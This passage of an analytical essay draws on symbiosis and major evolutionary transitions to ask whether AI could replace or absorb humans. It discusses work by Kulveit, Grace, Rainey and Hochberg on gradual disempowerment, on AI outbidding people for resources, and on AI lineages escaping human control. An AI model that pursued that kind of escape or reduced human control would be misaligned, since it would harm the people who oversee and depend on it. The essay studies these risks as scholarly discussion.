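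These advantages are greatest in software. Power stations and mechanical hands still have to be built, which takes factories as well as a good design. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, among others, for assuming that technology will progress without interruption. The objection matters here because AI depends on human institutions until every essential job has a substitute. If automation weakened training, investment or public order before then, replacement could stall partway.

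### A supplier that can bargain

The grain beetle's ancient symbiont barely reacted when *Sodalis* arrived, and no symbiont can defend its position the way people can. People can see a competitor coming years ahead, and they can strike, boycott a company, vote for new laws or require AI systems to have human approval.

But much of this power comes from being needed. A strike costs an employer less when machines can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that workers have received around 60 per cent of US income for more than a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy. People can influence companies as customers partly because they earn wages. If AI took most of the jobs, they could lose their influence both as workers and as customers unless governments redistributed the income.

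States have needed people too, as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that this need encouraged governments to provide schools and extend political rights. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to do either. Companies enriched by AI could also lobby against laws that protect human jobs. People may therefore bargain most effectively while AI still needs them, and the rules they make would have to last after that need weakens.

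Grace (2023) is more hopeful about bargaining between unequal parties. Some people argue that powerful AI would not trade with humans, just as humans do not trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace argues that they misidentify the obstacle. Ants could do many useful things for humans, such as cleaning pipes, chasing away other insects and finding leaks inside walls, and humans cannot force them to.

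A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3, and Grace estimates that $5 might be enough to attract them. Grace guesses they could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria floor for that price, while a human cleaner in the United States costs about $35 an hour. The deal fails because nobody can explain the task to the ants or agree on payment with them. AI systems can talk to people, so this obstacle would not apply to them.

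But ants can do things that humans cannot, whereas Grace accepts that AI may eventually do everything people can. People might keep some specialised roles for a while, since AI could become very powerful before it mastered every human task. Grace writes about trade, not symbiosis, but considers how long the weaker party would still have something to offer, which bears directly on replacement.

Trade can continue even when one party is better at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. An AI system with limited computing power might pay people to do a simple job so that it can do something more valuable. But the payment might not cover a person's food and housing. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making basic goods unaffordable even as the economy grows. People could then be unable to support themselves even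 though their work is still useful.

### A merger instead of a replacement

Some biologists expect a closer union between people and AI. They base this on major evolutionary transitions, in which separate living things became parts of a new individual. Complex cells arose this way from two ancient microbes. One gave rise to the cell's nucleus, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy.

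Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, proposed that people and AI could form such a union if children inherited AI from their parents. Society could give each child a device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices, so the AI would not have to be in the child's DNA. Natural selection could then act on each person and device as a pair.

Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg developed the idea in 2025. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they imagine people providing reproduction and energy while AI handles information. They see early signs of this in AI's influence on whom people meet and which jobs they get, and in people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. The Santa Fe Institute, where Hochberg is an external professor, reports that they suggest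 people could become components of a larger unit coordinated by AI. In this proposal, people would be absorbed and keep a necessary function rather than be replaced.

An obvious objection is that people built AI, whereas insects and their symbionts lived separately before they met, as did the ancestors of the nucleus and the mitochondrion. Rainey and Hochberg acknowledged this difference, and Rainey (2026) then made it the centre of a broader theory in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. In an autogenic transition, something produced within a lineage becomes an inherited part of a new individual.

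Rainey considers three routes to such a union:

- AI systems persist and change without reproducing, and influence which people have children.
- AI systems reproduce as separate lineages and form partnerships with people.
- Parents pass AI to their children as a regular part of their development.

In the first case, people would still be the only partner that reproduces, so the partnership would not form a complete new individual. In the other two cases it could, because people and AI could leave descendants together.

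People design AI systems, so they can decide what those systems need and who controls them. No symbiont had this advantage. *Buchnera*, for example, did not design the aphid. Rainey warns that the advantage may not last, and points to transmissible cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils. These tumours began as an animal's own cells and became separate lineages that spread from one animal to another. They show that something produced within a lineage can escape that lineage's control, although the tumours still need living animals.

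Rainey also describes how businesses might begin to reproduce. A company could store its routines and knowledge in an AI system, then copy the system to a new site and recruit staff there. Competition would favour businesses that copied themselves well, and these businesses would tend to keep workers who followed the AI's instructions. Businesses as a group would still need people, but they could easily replace any individual worker.

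Dependence alone would not create a merged mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, sets out five levels of connection between people and AI, from using a separate tool to sharing memories that both partners can revise. Nobody has shown that the highest level exists. A navigation system can become indispensable to a driver and still be a separate tool. Shi does not discuss replacement, but the driver can also switch to another system, so needing navigation does not mean needing a particular supplier.

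If people and AI did merge, Rainey thinks people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. The microbe that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus. Once selection acted on the merged whole, it would not matter which partner had created the other. People could remain necessary to AI indefinitely and still lose control over how they lived.
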